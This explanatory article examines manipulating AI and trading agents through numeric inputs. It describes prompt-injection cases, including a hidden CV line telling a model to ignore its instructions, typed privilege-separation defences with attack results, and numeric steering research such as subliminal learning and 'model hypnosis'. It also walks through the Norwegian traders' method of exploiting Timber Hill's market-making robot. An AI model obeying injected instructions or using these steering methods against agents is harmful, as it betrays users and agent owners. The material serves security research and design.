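# Manipulating goal-directed AI agents through narrow numeric input channels

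## Agents, numeric inputs and injected instructions

Manipulation through a numeric input channel means influencing an automated agent through the prices, quantities or scores it reads, without giving it any instruction. Most known cases come from financial and electricity markets, where programs have acted on numbers alone for decades. The subject drew wider interest when engineers began to build agents on large language models (programs such as ChatGPT and Claude, which read and write text), because one proposed defence for those agents is to let them read only numbers.

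### Agents and response rules

An agent is a program that takes in observations and chooses actions in pursuit of a set goal, such as maximizing profit or minimizing cost. The idea is older than language models. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) takes it from a 2003 textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which describes agents as systems that map a sequence of percepts (whatever the agent observes) to rational actions. This mapping is the agent's response rule. A programmer may write the rule by hand, or a training process may produce it, in which case perhaps nobody can write it down. The rule is separate from the goal, and can serve it well in ordinary conditions but badly in unusual ones.

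One convenient example is a market maker, a trader (nowadays usually a program) that continuously offers to buy and sell an asset and earns the gap between the two prices. Suppose it offers to buy a share at $10.00 and to sell one at $10.02. If one customer sells to it and another buys from it, it has made two cents and holds nothing. In *Limit order books*, a survey of the field, Gould, Porter and colleagues (2010) name two risks that the gap has to cover. The market maker may be left with shares it has no use for, and it may trade with people who know more about the share's value than it does. If it sells at $10.02 just before the price goes to $10.10, it has lost eight cents. So its response rule has to move both quotes when its data, which are all numbers, suggest a change.

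### Prompt injection, and why a number cannot hold a command

An agent built on a language model usually reads text, which can contain instructions. Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in the data a language model reads, so that it performs the attacker's task instead of the user's. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The candidate has no authority over the recruiter's software, and *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) includes that lack of authority in its definition of prompt injection.

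This happens because the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV reach the model as one run of text, and the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all of it. Nothing marks one part of the text as a command and another as data. Databases once had a similar weakness, but programmers can now send the query and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. David C thinks there is a good chance that language models will never have such a complete fix.

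Training has nonetheless made the attack much harder. In OpenAI's own tests of its three GPT-5.6 models, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI described a later model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly more robust than the strongest of those three. At a 3% success rate, an attacker who can make a hundred independent attempts still has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are probably not independent, so this is only a rough guide. The developer Simon Willison (2026) argues that even 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a cleverer approach would fail.

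A defence that does not rely on the model's judgement is therefore appealing. A numeric channel is an input that admits only numbers, true/false values or choices from a fixed list, and no free text. Suppose the recruiter's agent never receives the CV, only a field for years of experience, and ordinary software rejects anything in that field except digits. The hidden sentence can then no longer reach the agent. The number 12 may be false, but it contains no instruction. Jacob and colleagues base their defence, type-directed privilege separation, on this fact. They argue that a command needs some free text, which whole numbers and decimals do not contain, that a true/false value amounts to a choice between 1 and 0, and that a fixed list contains only phrases the designer has vetted.

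The one loophole is that a long enough series of numbers can spell out a sentence, since computers store letters as numbers (in ASCII, 98, 117, 121 is "buy"). Jacob and colleagues therefore cap the length of any list of values that reaches the agent. If the agent receives only a few bounded numbers and has no reason to decode them, the claim that no command can get through looks sound.

### The order book

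Much of the evidence about steering agents with numbers comes from exchanges, and understanding it requires knowing what an order book is. An order book lists the buy and sell orders waiting at an exchange, with their prices and sizes. More than half of the world's financial markets used one when Gould and colleagues wrote their survey. Here is an invented order book for a single share:

| Shares buyers want | Bid price | Offer price | Shares sellers offer |
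|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | $10.00 | $10.02 | 300 |
| 500 | $9.99 | $10.03 | 200 |
| 400 | $9.98 | $10.04 | 600 |

The highest bid is $10.00 and the lowest offer is $10.02. The two-cent difference is the spread. The mid price, halfway between them, is $10.01 and is often used as a single price for the share.

An order leaves the book when someone trades against it or when its owner cancels it. Cancelling is routine, so a cancelled order is not by itself a sign of manipulation. *Continuous-time Modeling of Bid-Ask Spread and Price Dynamics in Limit Order Books* (2013) attributes the high rate of cancellation largely to "fleeting" orders, which traders place between the best bid and the best offer and withdraw immediately if nobody takes them.

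Price impact is the amount by which a trade or order moves the price. Buying 500 shares from the book above uses up the 300 shares at $10.02 and the 200 at $10.03. The lowest offer is then $10.04, and the mid price rises by a cent to $10.02. An order can also move the price before anyone trades against it. A new bid for 100 shares at $10.01 becomes the best bid and raises the mid price by half a cent, while the same bid at $9.99 would leave the best prices unchanged. Price impact also includes the reactions of other traders watching the market. *The price impact of order book events* (2009) used market data to estimate how trades, waiting orders and cancellations each affect later prices, whereas earlier research had mostly looked at trades.

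Order-book imbalance boils the state of the book down to one figure. A common version takes the bid size as a share of the total size at the two best prices:

$$\text{imbalance} = \frac{\text{bid size}}{\text{bid size} + \text{offer size}}$$

It runs from 0 (all sellers) to 1 (all buyers). For the book in the table, it is 300/600, or 0.5. Adding a bid for 900 more shares at $10.00 raises it to 1,200/1,500, or 0.8, and cancelling that bid returns it to 0.5. Neither best price changes, and nobody trades.

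Traders watch this figure because it helps predict the direction of the next price change. Gould and Bonart (2015), in *Queue Imbalance as a One-Tick-Ahead Price Predictor in a Limit Order Book*, tested it on ten heavily traded Nasdaq stocks throughout 2014. They measured imbalance on a scale from −1 to 1, where the two states above are 0 and 0.6. For all ten stocks, imbalance had a strongly significant relationship with the direction of the next change in the mid price. For stocks priced under $50, their forecast predicted the direction about 50–60% better than one that ignores imbalance. The improvement was 10–30% for stocks above $100, where the minimum price step of one cent is small relative to the price.

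*Trade arrival dynamics and quote imbalance in a limit order book* (2013) found that the average next price move is typically well below the spread even when the book is very lopsided, so imbalance alone does not offer a straightforward profit. A market maker can still use it, because it only needs to avoid selling just before a rise. *Optimal liquidity-based trading tactics* (2018) examined a week of order-by-order records from September 2014 and concluded that traders' decisions depend on the state of the book, and that they use imbalance to predict the next price move. *Limit Order Strategic Placement with Adverse Selection Risk and the Role of Latency* (2016) describes participants who step in when the imbalance is strong and stay inactive when it is weak.

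The market maker could use this figure to adjust its quotes, raising both by a cent when imbalance exceeds 0.7 and lowering both by a cent when it falls below 0.3. This rule is sensible given the evidence, but someone with shares to sell can exploit it by placing the 900-share bid, waiting for the quotes to rise to $10.01 and $10.03, selling to the market maker at $10.01 instead of $10.00, and cancelling the bid. Placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution is spoofing, an offence in the United States. Manipulating the market maker this way is an example of steering, which means causing an agent to take actions that serve the attacker while the agent still pursues its own goal.

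### How a number can mislead

The exchange reported the 900-share bid correctly, and anyone could have sold to it while it lasted. The bid was an induced value, a correctly reported number that someone acted to bring about because an agent would react to it. Similarly, a speed camera accurately records the speed of a driver who brakes because of the camera and accelerates once past it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes the same issue in a design where a model may answer only yes or no to whether a file contains an invoice. The paper points out that a malicious file can still trick the model into answering yes, but that the attacker could get the same answer by supplying an actual invoice.

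A falsified value, by contrast, does not match the quantity it is supposed to measure. For example, a job applicant with four years of experience might enter twelve on the form. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a version of this with language models, in which hidden instructions in a CV cannot reach the model that compares the candidates but can trick the separate model that reads the CV into reporting many years of experience. Falsified values can be caught by checking them. A call to a former employer would show that the twelve years are false, whereas an inspection of the speed camera would find no fault.

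The line between false and induced values is a little blurred. The 900-share bid belongs with the induced values because an order book records orders, and the order existed. But one could call the bid false because its owner did not want 900 shares.

The remaining possibility is to keep the value the same and change only its presentation, meaning its format or its place in a list. For example, a subscription that costs $365 a year sounds cheaper at $1 a day. A conventional program that first converts both prices to the same unit cannot react to the difference. A language model receives digits as text, so the wording or order of the figures might affect its output.

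### Steering without a new goal

Tests of prompt injection mostly measure whether the agent took up a different task, rather than whether an outsider who cannot insert an instruction can still choose what the agent does. In *PIPETTE* (2026), an attack succeeds when the agent completes the injected task, which differs from the user's, and the attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which this happens. A second measure records whether the user's own task was completed. Such a test would not count the market maker as compromised, since nobody injected a task and it went on quoting two prices to earn the spread, even though it bought at a price that somebody else had arranged. An experiment on steering therefore has to specify which change in the agent's decision counts as a success.

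Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from the attacks they set out to stop, because such inputs may do harm but do not fundamentally alter the agent's task. That is a reasonable way to define prompt injection, but an agent's owner may still lose money to the attacks it excludes. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, draw a similar distinction within prompt injection. An injected instruction makes the agent perform the attacker's task, while injected data leaves it performing the user's task on data that the attacker controls. Against the best agent defences they tried, injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time and injected data up to 50%. Their attacks forged records inside free text, which a numeric channel would block, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about agents that read only numbers. The results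 do show that a defence can stop nearly all injected instructions and still perform poorly against misleading data.

An agent's response rule can be written as a function *f*, so that an agent that observes *x* does *f*(*x*). An attacker who replaces the agent's goal makes it behave as though it had a different *f*, whereas one who steers it leaves *f* unchanged and looks for a reachable *x* that produces the desired action. Steering is therefore limited to actions that *f* already assigns to some reachable input. The market maker in the example can raise its quotes, lower them or leave them unchanged, but no imbalance figure will make it transfer its cash to the attacker. Steering can still be profitable if the attacker can predict the response and moving the number costs less than the response brings in. For the seller with the 900-share bid, that cost came from the risk that somebody would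 sell 900 shares into the bid first.

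## A proposal to pass language-model agents only numbers and fixed choices

In September 2025, Jacob and colleagues proposed type-directed privilege separation, which splits an agent between two language models. The first reads untrusted text but cannot act. It can pass only numbers, true/false values and choices from a fixed list to the second, which takes the actions.

### The Dual LLM pattern and its relatives

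The division into two models comes from the Dual LLM pattern, which Simon Willison described in 2023. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain, a privileged model takes the user's instructions, plans the work and uses tools such as email. A quarantined model processes untrusted text and has no tools. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a message, ordinary software stores it under a label, say VAR. The privileged model can order an email to VAR without seeing the address, which the software fills in when the email is sent. A command hidden in the message can corrupt the contents of VAR, but it never reaches the privileged model.

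This also means the privileged model cannot base a decision on anything in the text. A shopping agent could not prefer the product with better reviews. Jacob and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes software bugs but cannot read the bug report, so it would have to guess what is wrong in a collection of perhaps thousands of files.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe several other patterns, all of which give up some flexibility so that untrusted input cannot trigger a harmful action. In the action-selector pattern, the model picks from a menu of actions and never sees their results. In plan-then-execute, it commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside data. For example, an assistant asked to send today's schedule to the user's boss would commit to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. Text hidden in a calendar entry could then change the email's contents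 but not its recipient. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes another two-model design, with added checks for unsafe flows of data.

The design most similar to Jacob and colleagues' is the map-reduce pattern, in which a separate model reads each document. Software can check that this model's output is, for example, a number before another model receives it. Jacob and colleagues extended this idea to combinations of several data types and measured how well agents work under the restriction.

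### How the typed version works

The designer first writes a form, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. Each field holds an integer (such as a review score of 7), a decimal number (a price of 14.49), a true/false value (whether a file contains an invoice) or a choice from a vetted list ("Friday 15:00"), so an attacker can't put their own words in any field.

The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and fills in the form. To make sure its output fits the form, the design uses a feature, offered by most model providers, that forces a model's output into a given format. The privileged model then reads the form and chooses an action. A form may also contain a list of values, but only a short one.

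The privileged model may send the quarantined model anything, and the quarantined model may read anything. An attacker might well take control of the quarantined model, so the design lets it influence actions only through the form.

### Three test agents

Jacob and colleagues built an undefended and a defended version of three agents.

The first agent shops in WebShop, a simulated store with roughly 1.2 million products. The attacker is a reviewer who wants the agent to pass over the product the user asked for. The attacker adds a notice in capital letters to the end of one review, claiming that the product is a federally banned substance and telling the agent to go back. In the defended version, the quarantined model turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant the review is. The privileged model uses the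 median of each score and the number of reviews, along with the rest of the product page.

The second agent arranges meetings by email. The attacker is the person emailing the user, who asks for the user's calendar with all its event descriptions. The defended version reduces the email thread to a list of proposed times, each from a fixed set of slots. Jacob and colleagues tested it on 100 pairs of simulated people. They put a marker word in every event description and counted an attack as successful if the word appeared in an outgoing email.

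The third agent repairs software, and its attacker adds a request for an extra file to the bug report. In the defended version, the quarantined model investigates the report and fills in a form with a bug category from a list of about fifty, an estimate of the repair's size, and a list of suspicious passages, identified by file number and line number. A planning model that has seen only this form writes three repair plans. Another model, which has read the bug report, picks the best plan but may return only its number. The privileged model then repairs the software using the form and the chosen plan. The test used 180 real bug reports.

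| Agent | Model | Tasks completed: undefended | Tasks completed: defended | Attack success: undefended | Attack success: defended |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

In runs without an attack, the defence did not measurably reduce task completion for the shopping and calendar agents, although the shopping agent succeeded only a fifth of the time and so had little performance to lose. The bug fixer made about a third fewer successful repairs. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to the importance of the written explanation in real bug reports, and they expect stronger models to do better. The loss in performance therefore seems to depend on how much of the useful information can be expressed as numbers and fixed choices.

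The undefended attack rates may not apply to newer models or other attacks. The 98.9% figure, for example, comes from a polite request for a file with a meaningless name, which a model could easily take for part of the job. The zero rates for the defended agents should hold for any model, because they follow from the design. Jacob and colleagues attacked these agents only as a check.

### What the guarantee covers

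The proposal guarantees that a typed field cannot deliver an attacker's command to the privileged model, but it does not cover text that reaches the model by another route. The experiment treated only the reviews as untrusted, so the shopping agent still reads the seller's product description as ordinary text, and a dishonest seller could put a command there.

The calendar agent has a less obvious gap. Its quarantined model also writes a free-text description of the meeting, which the software copies into the user's calendar without showing it to the privileged model. This is safe at the time, but the privileged model has access to the calendar and might read the description when it arranges the next meeting, unless the designer also treats old calendar entries as untrusted.

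The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the values are true, because Jacob and colleagues exclude misleading inputs from their threat model. They list this as a limitation, noting that an attacker could get the quarantined model to pass irrelevant information that misleads the privileged model.

This exclusion is mostly fair. Checking a value's format cannot establish whether the value is true, and people who read reviews face the same problem. No guarantee would be possible if deception were included. But the excluded attacks matter much more for some agents than for others. No list of meeting times will make the calendar agent send out its event descriptions, so the zero there rules out the harm itself. In the shopping test, the attacker wanted the agent to buy something else, and false scores might achieve that without any command. The bug fixer is somewhere in between. An attacker cannot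 use its form to request a new file, but could point the agent to a sound login check and label it as faulty logic, which might lead the agent to weaken the check. Jacob and colleagues did not test this attack.

### Fake reviews and the median

In this invented example, a product has five honest reviews, with support scores of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, and its seller adds fake reviews that each score 10.

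| Fake reviews | Median score | Average score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 10 | 7.2 |

Four fakes cannot push the median above 5, the highest honest score. Once fakes are in the majority, the seller can set the median to any score, and with six fakes it is a worse guide than the average. The median's resistance to a few fakes also limits what the shopping test can show about false scores. The attacker in that test altered only one review per product, and one bad score would usually have little effect on the median even if the quarantined model had followed the attacker's instructions completely.

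None of the six fake reviews contains a command. The quarantined model has worked correctly, since the reviews are enthusiastic, and if they are well written they will score highly for relevance too. The privileged model receives a median of 10 from eleven reviews instead of a median of 4 from five. Jacob and colleagues included the number of reviews so that the agent would notice a small sample, but here the higher count makes the product look more trustworthy. If the agent buys the product, the seller has steered it with a falsified value. Doing the same for a product with a thousand honest reviews would take more than a thousand fake ones, so the defence against this attack is really the difficulty of posting enough fake reviews.

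Even a number that nobody has falsified can lead an agent to take drastic action. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a planning model that received the amounts and dates of transactions but not their subject lines. It flagged a large transaction as suspicious and changed a password without checking the subject line. The system's information-flow rules worked as intended, but the model made a bad decision based on partial data. Agents that trade on market data can make the same kind of mistake.

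### Can numbers carry a message?

The design assumes that a number cannot hold a command, but numbers can encode text. Limiting the length of lists only partly prevents this, because a single integer with no upper limit can be as long as a list. At three digits per letter, a 300-digit integer can encode 100 letters. A careful designer would therefore also limit the size of each number, as with the 0-to-10 review scores. For the attack to work, the model would also have to decode the number and then obey it, which seems unlikely unless something prompts it to try. None of the three experiments included such an attack.

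A stranger exception is subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. Software discards any output that contains anything else. A "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, then trains on the lists (10,000 of them in Nief and colleagues' own experiments). In some cases, the student then names the cat as its favourite animal far more often than it did before training, although no human reader could find that preference in the numbers.

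This finding concerns training, which changes how a model responds to input, whereas an agent that only reads a form at run time still responds by the same rule. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain why this difference matters in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. Instructing the teacher model to love cats shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, which slightly changes the numbers it produces. Each training example then moves the student very slightly in the same direction, and these shifts accumulate. The link between the direction and the numbers is largely specific to one model, so the effect rarely passes between different models.

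Reading the numbers alone does not seem to be enough. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues asked other models to judge the lists and also put the lists in a model's prompt as examples, but neither method revealed the trait.

Later studies have reproduced the effect but found it erratic:

- Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, tested five open models with numbers and other kinds of data. In 678 of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. A teacher that loved emerald, for instance, could raise the student's preference for green by more than its preference for emerald.
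- Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when training adjusts all of a model's weights. It appeared only with LoRA, a cheaper method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights alone. Blank and colleagues likewise saw it only with this kind of training.
- The effect also depends on the wording around the question. In one of Nief and colleagues' tests, a student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with an empty one. The untrained model did so 8.9% of the time.
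- *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer in only one of four models when a prompt gave the teacher its preference.

Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe found a very strong one. Different training settings may explain the disagreement. It is also unclear whether LoRA explains the original results, because the most consistent of them came from OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models. The practical risk for an agent's owner comes from training the agent on numbers that someone else's copy of the same model produced.

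Numbers can also affect a model's behaviour in unexpected ways at run time. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues told a small Qwen model that it loved the number 23, which raised the probability that it would name the cat as its favourite animal from 1% to 90%. But the number came inside a written sentence, which a typed field would not allow. The effect also looks weaker in broader tests. In *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry*, Velmurugan (2026) tested 18 animals with about a thousand numbers and found only a weak association in two Llama models and no positive association in two small Qwen models.

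Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026) present the most serious challenge to the premise in *Model Hypnosis*, because their inputs look a lot like a handoff. They gave models a block of 12 data fields, such as priority and retry count, each with six possible values, followed by an unrelated question. They tried 12,000 random combinations, estimated how far each value shifted the answer, then combined values that shifted it in the same direction. When asked whether it preferred the number 5 or 7, Qwen3-14B almost never chose 5 with one combination and almost always chose it with another. This may be partly because the second combination set both priority and retry count to 5. But they also raised the rate at which another Qwen model said it was conscious from 0% to 78%.

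A list of ten animals chosen from a menu of 200 moved Claude Sonnet 5 from 0% to 100% "yes" on the same question. Such a list would count as a set of fixed choices under Jacob and colleagues' rules if the designer allowed ten entries. Each animal on the menu would pass a safety check, so checking the options one at a time would miss combinations that change the model's answer.

These questions had no agreed answer, and the researchers controlled every field and ran thousands of trials. An attacker might be able to run the trials on a different model, since combinations found on one model often pushed others in the same direction. No one has tested whether the method could change a decision for which the agent has good evidence, such as a purchase. The shopping agent would be a poor target anyway, because all its reviews reach the privileged model as two medians and a count. The bug fixer's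 list of files, line numbers and categories gives an attacker more values to manipulate.

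## Two day traders and the Timber Hill share-trading robot

Share-trading programs have long worked under roughly the restriction that Jacob and colleagues propose for language models. In late 2007 and early 2008, two Norwegian day traders (people who buy and sell shares within a day and hold none overnight) still managed to control what one of these programs did by trading with it. Prosecutors charged both with market manipulation, and Norway's Supreme Court acquitted them on 2 May 2012. Its judgment, Norges Høyesterett's *HR-2012-00919-A* (2012), describes the method in detail, and by then nobody disputed the facts.

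### The flaw and the three phases

The program belonged to Timber Hill, a firm specialising in automated trading. According to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*, Timber Hill was a unit of the American company Interactive Brokers. The program, which everyone in the case called the robot, acted as a market maker on the Oslo stock exchange, usually throughout the trading day.

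The two traders, who did not know each other, each noticed that the robot moved both of its quotes after every trade, however few shares had changed hands and whether or not the trade had used up its whole order. They guessed that a computer was setting the prices. One of them, Svend Egil Larsen, told a Norwegian newspaper that he had not set out to trick it. "After acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves," he said, as Information Age reported.

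A purchase of ten shares is much weaker evidence than a purchase of a thousand that the buyer knows something the market maker doesn't, but the robot's response rule treated them alike. Norges Høyesterett divides the traders' method into three phases:

1. The trader bought a relatively large block of shares at the robot's normal selling price. The robot raised both quotes, and the trade confirmation showed that the seller was Timber Hill.
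2. The trader bought a small number of shares at the new price, leaving most of the robot's offer untouched. The robot withdrew the rest of the offer and raised both quotes again. The trader repeated this until the robot's buying price was high enough.
3. The trader sold all the shares back to the robot. It lowered its quotes as the sales went through, so the last shares fetched less than the first.

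The traders also used the method in reverse. They sold a large block of shares, pushed the price down with small sales, and then bought the shares back at the lower price.

The robot reacted to induced values, since each trade took place and the exchange recorded it correctly. The traders meant every order to result in a trade, which distinguishes their method from spoofing. They took some risk and occasionally lost money.

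The method worked only in illiquid shares, which few people trade. The three in the indictment were Hafslund B, Wilh. Wilhelmsen and Odfjell B. In a more heavily traded share, other sellers might have undercut the robot's raised price or sold their own shares to it before the trader could. The sequence had to be quick for the same reason, and it usually took a few minutes.

One trader faced 42 counts covering 21 November 2007 to 31 March 2008 and made a gross gain of NOK 243,000. The other faced 30 counts covering 9 January to 14 March 2008 and made NOK 156,442. Together, they made an average of about NOK 5,500 per count before brokerage fees.

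### A worked example

Suppose the robot buys at 99 and sells at 100, raises both prices by 1 whenever someone buys from it, and lowers both by 1 whenever someone sells to it. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Trader's action | Shares | Price | Robot's quotes afterwards |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Buy | 1,000 | 100 | 100 / 101 |
| Buy | 10 | 101 | 101 / 102 |
| Buy | 10 | 102 | 102 / 103 |
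| Buy | 10 | 103 | 103 / 104 |
| Buy | 10 | 104 | 104 / 105 |
| Sell | 520 | 104 | 103 / 104 |
| Sell | 520 | 103 | 102 / 103 |

The trader pays 104,100 for 1,040 shares and sells them for 107,640, a gain of 3,540.

Nearly all of this comes from the forty shares bought in the second phase. Without them, the trader would sell the first thousand shares back in two halves, at 100 and 99, and lose 500. With one ten-share purchase the trader would gain 495, and with two, 1,500. Each small purchase adds about 1,000 because it raises the resale price of a thousand shares by 1, while the trader pays the higher price on only ten.

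The profit depends on using small trades to move the price and large trades to take advantage of the move. Trades of equal size would only have broken even. For example, a trader who bought three blocks of 1,000 shares at 100, 101 and 102 could sell them back at 102, 101 and 100.

### Making the quotes depend on trade size

An obvious repair is to make the robot respond in proportion to the number of shares traded. Suppose its quotes rise by 0.5 for every 1,000 shares bought. The first purchase moves them from 99/100 to 99.50/100.50, and each ten-share purchase then adds 0.005. After the same five purchases, the robot's buying price is 99.52. The trader has paid about 104,020 and, even if the robot takes all 1,040 shares at that price, gets back about 103,501, a loss of about 520. If the trader sells in two equal lots and the robot lowers its quotes after the first, the loss grows to about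 655.

Traders no longer gain anything by splitting an order into small purchases, because a hundred purchases of ten shares move the quotes exactly as far as one purchase of a thousand.

There is still a gap. If the robot were willing to trade 3,000 shares at a single price, a trader could buy that many at 100, raise the buying price to 100.50, and sell them all back for a gain of 1,500. The robot therefore also needs a limit on how much it will trade before it updates its quotes. Let *s* be the spread, *λ* the movement in the quotes per share, and *Q* the largest trade the robot accepts at one price. If it starts from the same quotes and nobody else trades, buying shares and selling them back cannot make money as long as

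$$\lambda Q \leq s$$

In the example *λQ* is 0.0005 × 1,000, or 0.5, and the spread is 1. With a limit of 3,000 shares, *λQ* is 1.5 and the rule fails. (A general theorem in the study of price impact also connects proportional responses to the absence of profitable round trips.)

The designer can't satisfy this condition by making *λ* almost zero, because the robot would then keep selling at 100 to people who knew the share was worth 110. The robot could instead widen the spread or offer fewer shares at a time, but either change would make it a less attractive trading partner.

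Timber Hill had been adjusting the price after every trade, whether or not the whole available volume had been sold. According to the Supreme Court's brief account (Norges Høyesterett), the firm stopped doing this. That would fit a proportional rule, but also a rule that moves the quotes only when somebody takes the entire order. The second rule is safe in the example if every order is for 1,000 shares. If the robot sometimes offered only ten, a trader could again raise the price cheaply by buying all ten.

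Frode Helmich Pedersen writes in *The Case of the Stupid Robot*, a study of the reasoning in the three judgments, that Timber Hill had employees who oversaw the robot and adjusted it when necessary. A witness from the firm told the appeal court that these trades had probably gone unnoticed because they involved little money and rarely traded shares. The firm corrected the program after an alert from the exchange.

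The exchange noticed the suspicious trading much more easily than the firm did, because its surveillance system raised automatic alarms. It examined well over a hundred episodes, which were each small enough for the firm to miss but together formed a conspicuous pattern. In most of the suspicious episodes, three member firms accounted for 80–90% of the trading, according to *Robotsaken* (Kjøde, 2010), a presentation on the investigation. On 14 March 2008, the price of Odfjell B became so volatile that the head of surveillance halted trading in it.

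### Three courts, two acquittals

The Oslo District Court convicted both men in October 2010. It gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days and confiscated NOK 165,000 and NOK 105,000 respectively. The defence argued that the traders did not cause the price changes, since Timber Hill issued the new quotes. The court disagreed, because the traders knew how the robot would respond and made the small purchases solely to get that response.

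It was less clear whom the traders had misled. The defence said that Timber Hill should be treated like a human trader, who would have learned from such mistakes. In the judgment, as Kjøde quotes it, the court answered that the traders were charged with misleading the market and had done so by misleading Timber Hill's machine. Pedersen finds this inconsistent, because the court treated the robot both as a mechanical tool and as something that could be deceived. The inconsistency seems real, but it matters little to whether the traders steered the robot. They only needed to predict its response, which was easy because its rule ignored trade size.

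The Court of Appeal acquitted both men in October 2011. It agreed that they had caused the price changes, but gave more weight to the fact that the trades were real and that the robot's programming had failed to interpret them properly. The prosecution appealed to the Supreme Court.

All five Supreme Court judges found that the conduct fell within the wording of the ban on market manipulation. The Securities Trading Act, which followed a 2003 European Union directive, defined manipulation to include trades or orders that were likely to give false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a share, or that secured its price at an abnormal or artificial level.

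On misleading signals, Judge Webster, writing for the majority, accepted that much ordinary share trading aims only to profit from short-term price swings, but these traders had created the swing themselves. The court's expert witnesses thought that a rational observer would not be misled, since nobody who wanted the shares would leave most of a cheap offer untouched and then buy at a higher price. Webster replied that only a trained observer would recognize this. Other traders could see that the orders came through the same broker, but not that one person had placed them all.

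On artificial prices, Webster found that the prices came from the robot's automatic response rather than from ordinary supply and demand. The Court of Appeal had thought that a trader "secured" an artificial price only if it lasted for some time. But in July 2011 the EU's Court of Justice had ruled otherwise in a case where a trader pushed a share down to €73 for one second and bought 4,350 shares. The price soon settled at €80.15, giving the trader a gain of nearly 10%. Under that ruling, the few minutes that the prices lasted in Oslo were plainly long enough for the traders to have "secured" them.

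### Why the majority still acquitted

The acquittal was based on an unwritten exception in Norwegian criminal law for conduct that fits the wording of an offence but that the legislature did not intend to punish. The ban on market manipulation needs a similar exception. Norway's Supreme Court points out that an investor who buys a large holding in small pieces to avoid driving up the price also gives a misleading impression of demand, yet nobody prosecutes this.

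The Act also contained a written exception for trades that had a legitimate reason and followed a market practice approved by Finanstilsynet, Norway's financial regulator. Finanstilsynet had approved no such practice, so the traders could not rely on that exception. Webster held that the unwritten exception could still apply, and that the main considerations were how the market regarded the conduct and whether it had harmed or could have harmed the market.

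She acknowledged that the traders plainly intended to manipulate the price and had no worthy purpose in doing so. Several considerations nevertheless led her to acquit them, "with doubt":

- **Openness.** The traders gave no false information, and the price rose because of how Timber Hill had programmed its robot.
- **Small harm.** They were small operators in little-traded shares. Because they usually took less than the available volume, the experts thought that other traders had not read their purchases as a sign that the share was underpriced. The price returned to normal within minutes.
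- **Removing an inefficiency.** Timber Hill stopped its irrational price changes. The experts and a number of other market participants also regarded the method as generally accepted.
- **The owner's design choice.** A firm might reasonably choose a cheap, imperfect program and accept that others will sometimes profit from it, because a better one would cost more than the losses. Webster was reluctant to use criminal law to stop other investors from adapting to a pattern that a firm had programmed in advance.

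The last consideration seems to deserve the most weight, since traders routinely predict and adapt to one another's behaviour, and it would be strange if a firm could make it illegal to exploit its predictable behaviour just by automating it. But the consideration fits Timber Hill less well than firms in general, because the company's witness described an oversight, not a deliberate decision to tolerate some losses.

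The argument about removing an inefficiency is weaker. The traders presumably wanted the robot to stay as it was, and if Pedersen is right that the firm acted on a warning from the exchange, they helped to fix it only because their trading set off the alarms.

### The dissent

Judges Endresen and Falkanger agreed with Webster. Judge Tønder, joined by Judge Tjomsland, would have convicted, so the vote was three to two.

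In Tønder's view, the traders had created an artificial price solely to profit from it, which was not a legitimate reason. If they had wanted to expose a weakness in the robot, they could have told Finanstilsynet and asked whether they could keep using it, but they exploited it repeatedly until they were caught.

Tønder also rejected the comparison with an incompetent human trader. A person who traded like this would soon notice the losses and stop, but the robot could not correct itself and would continue until the people responsible for it discovered the problem. The traders could therefore continue for months, producing artificial prices each time. He considered those prices the central issue and did not think bad programming excused them.

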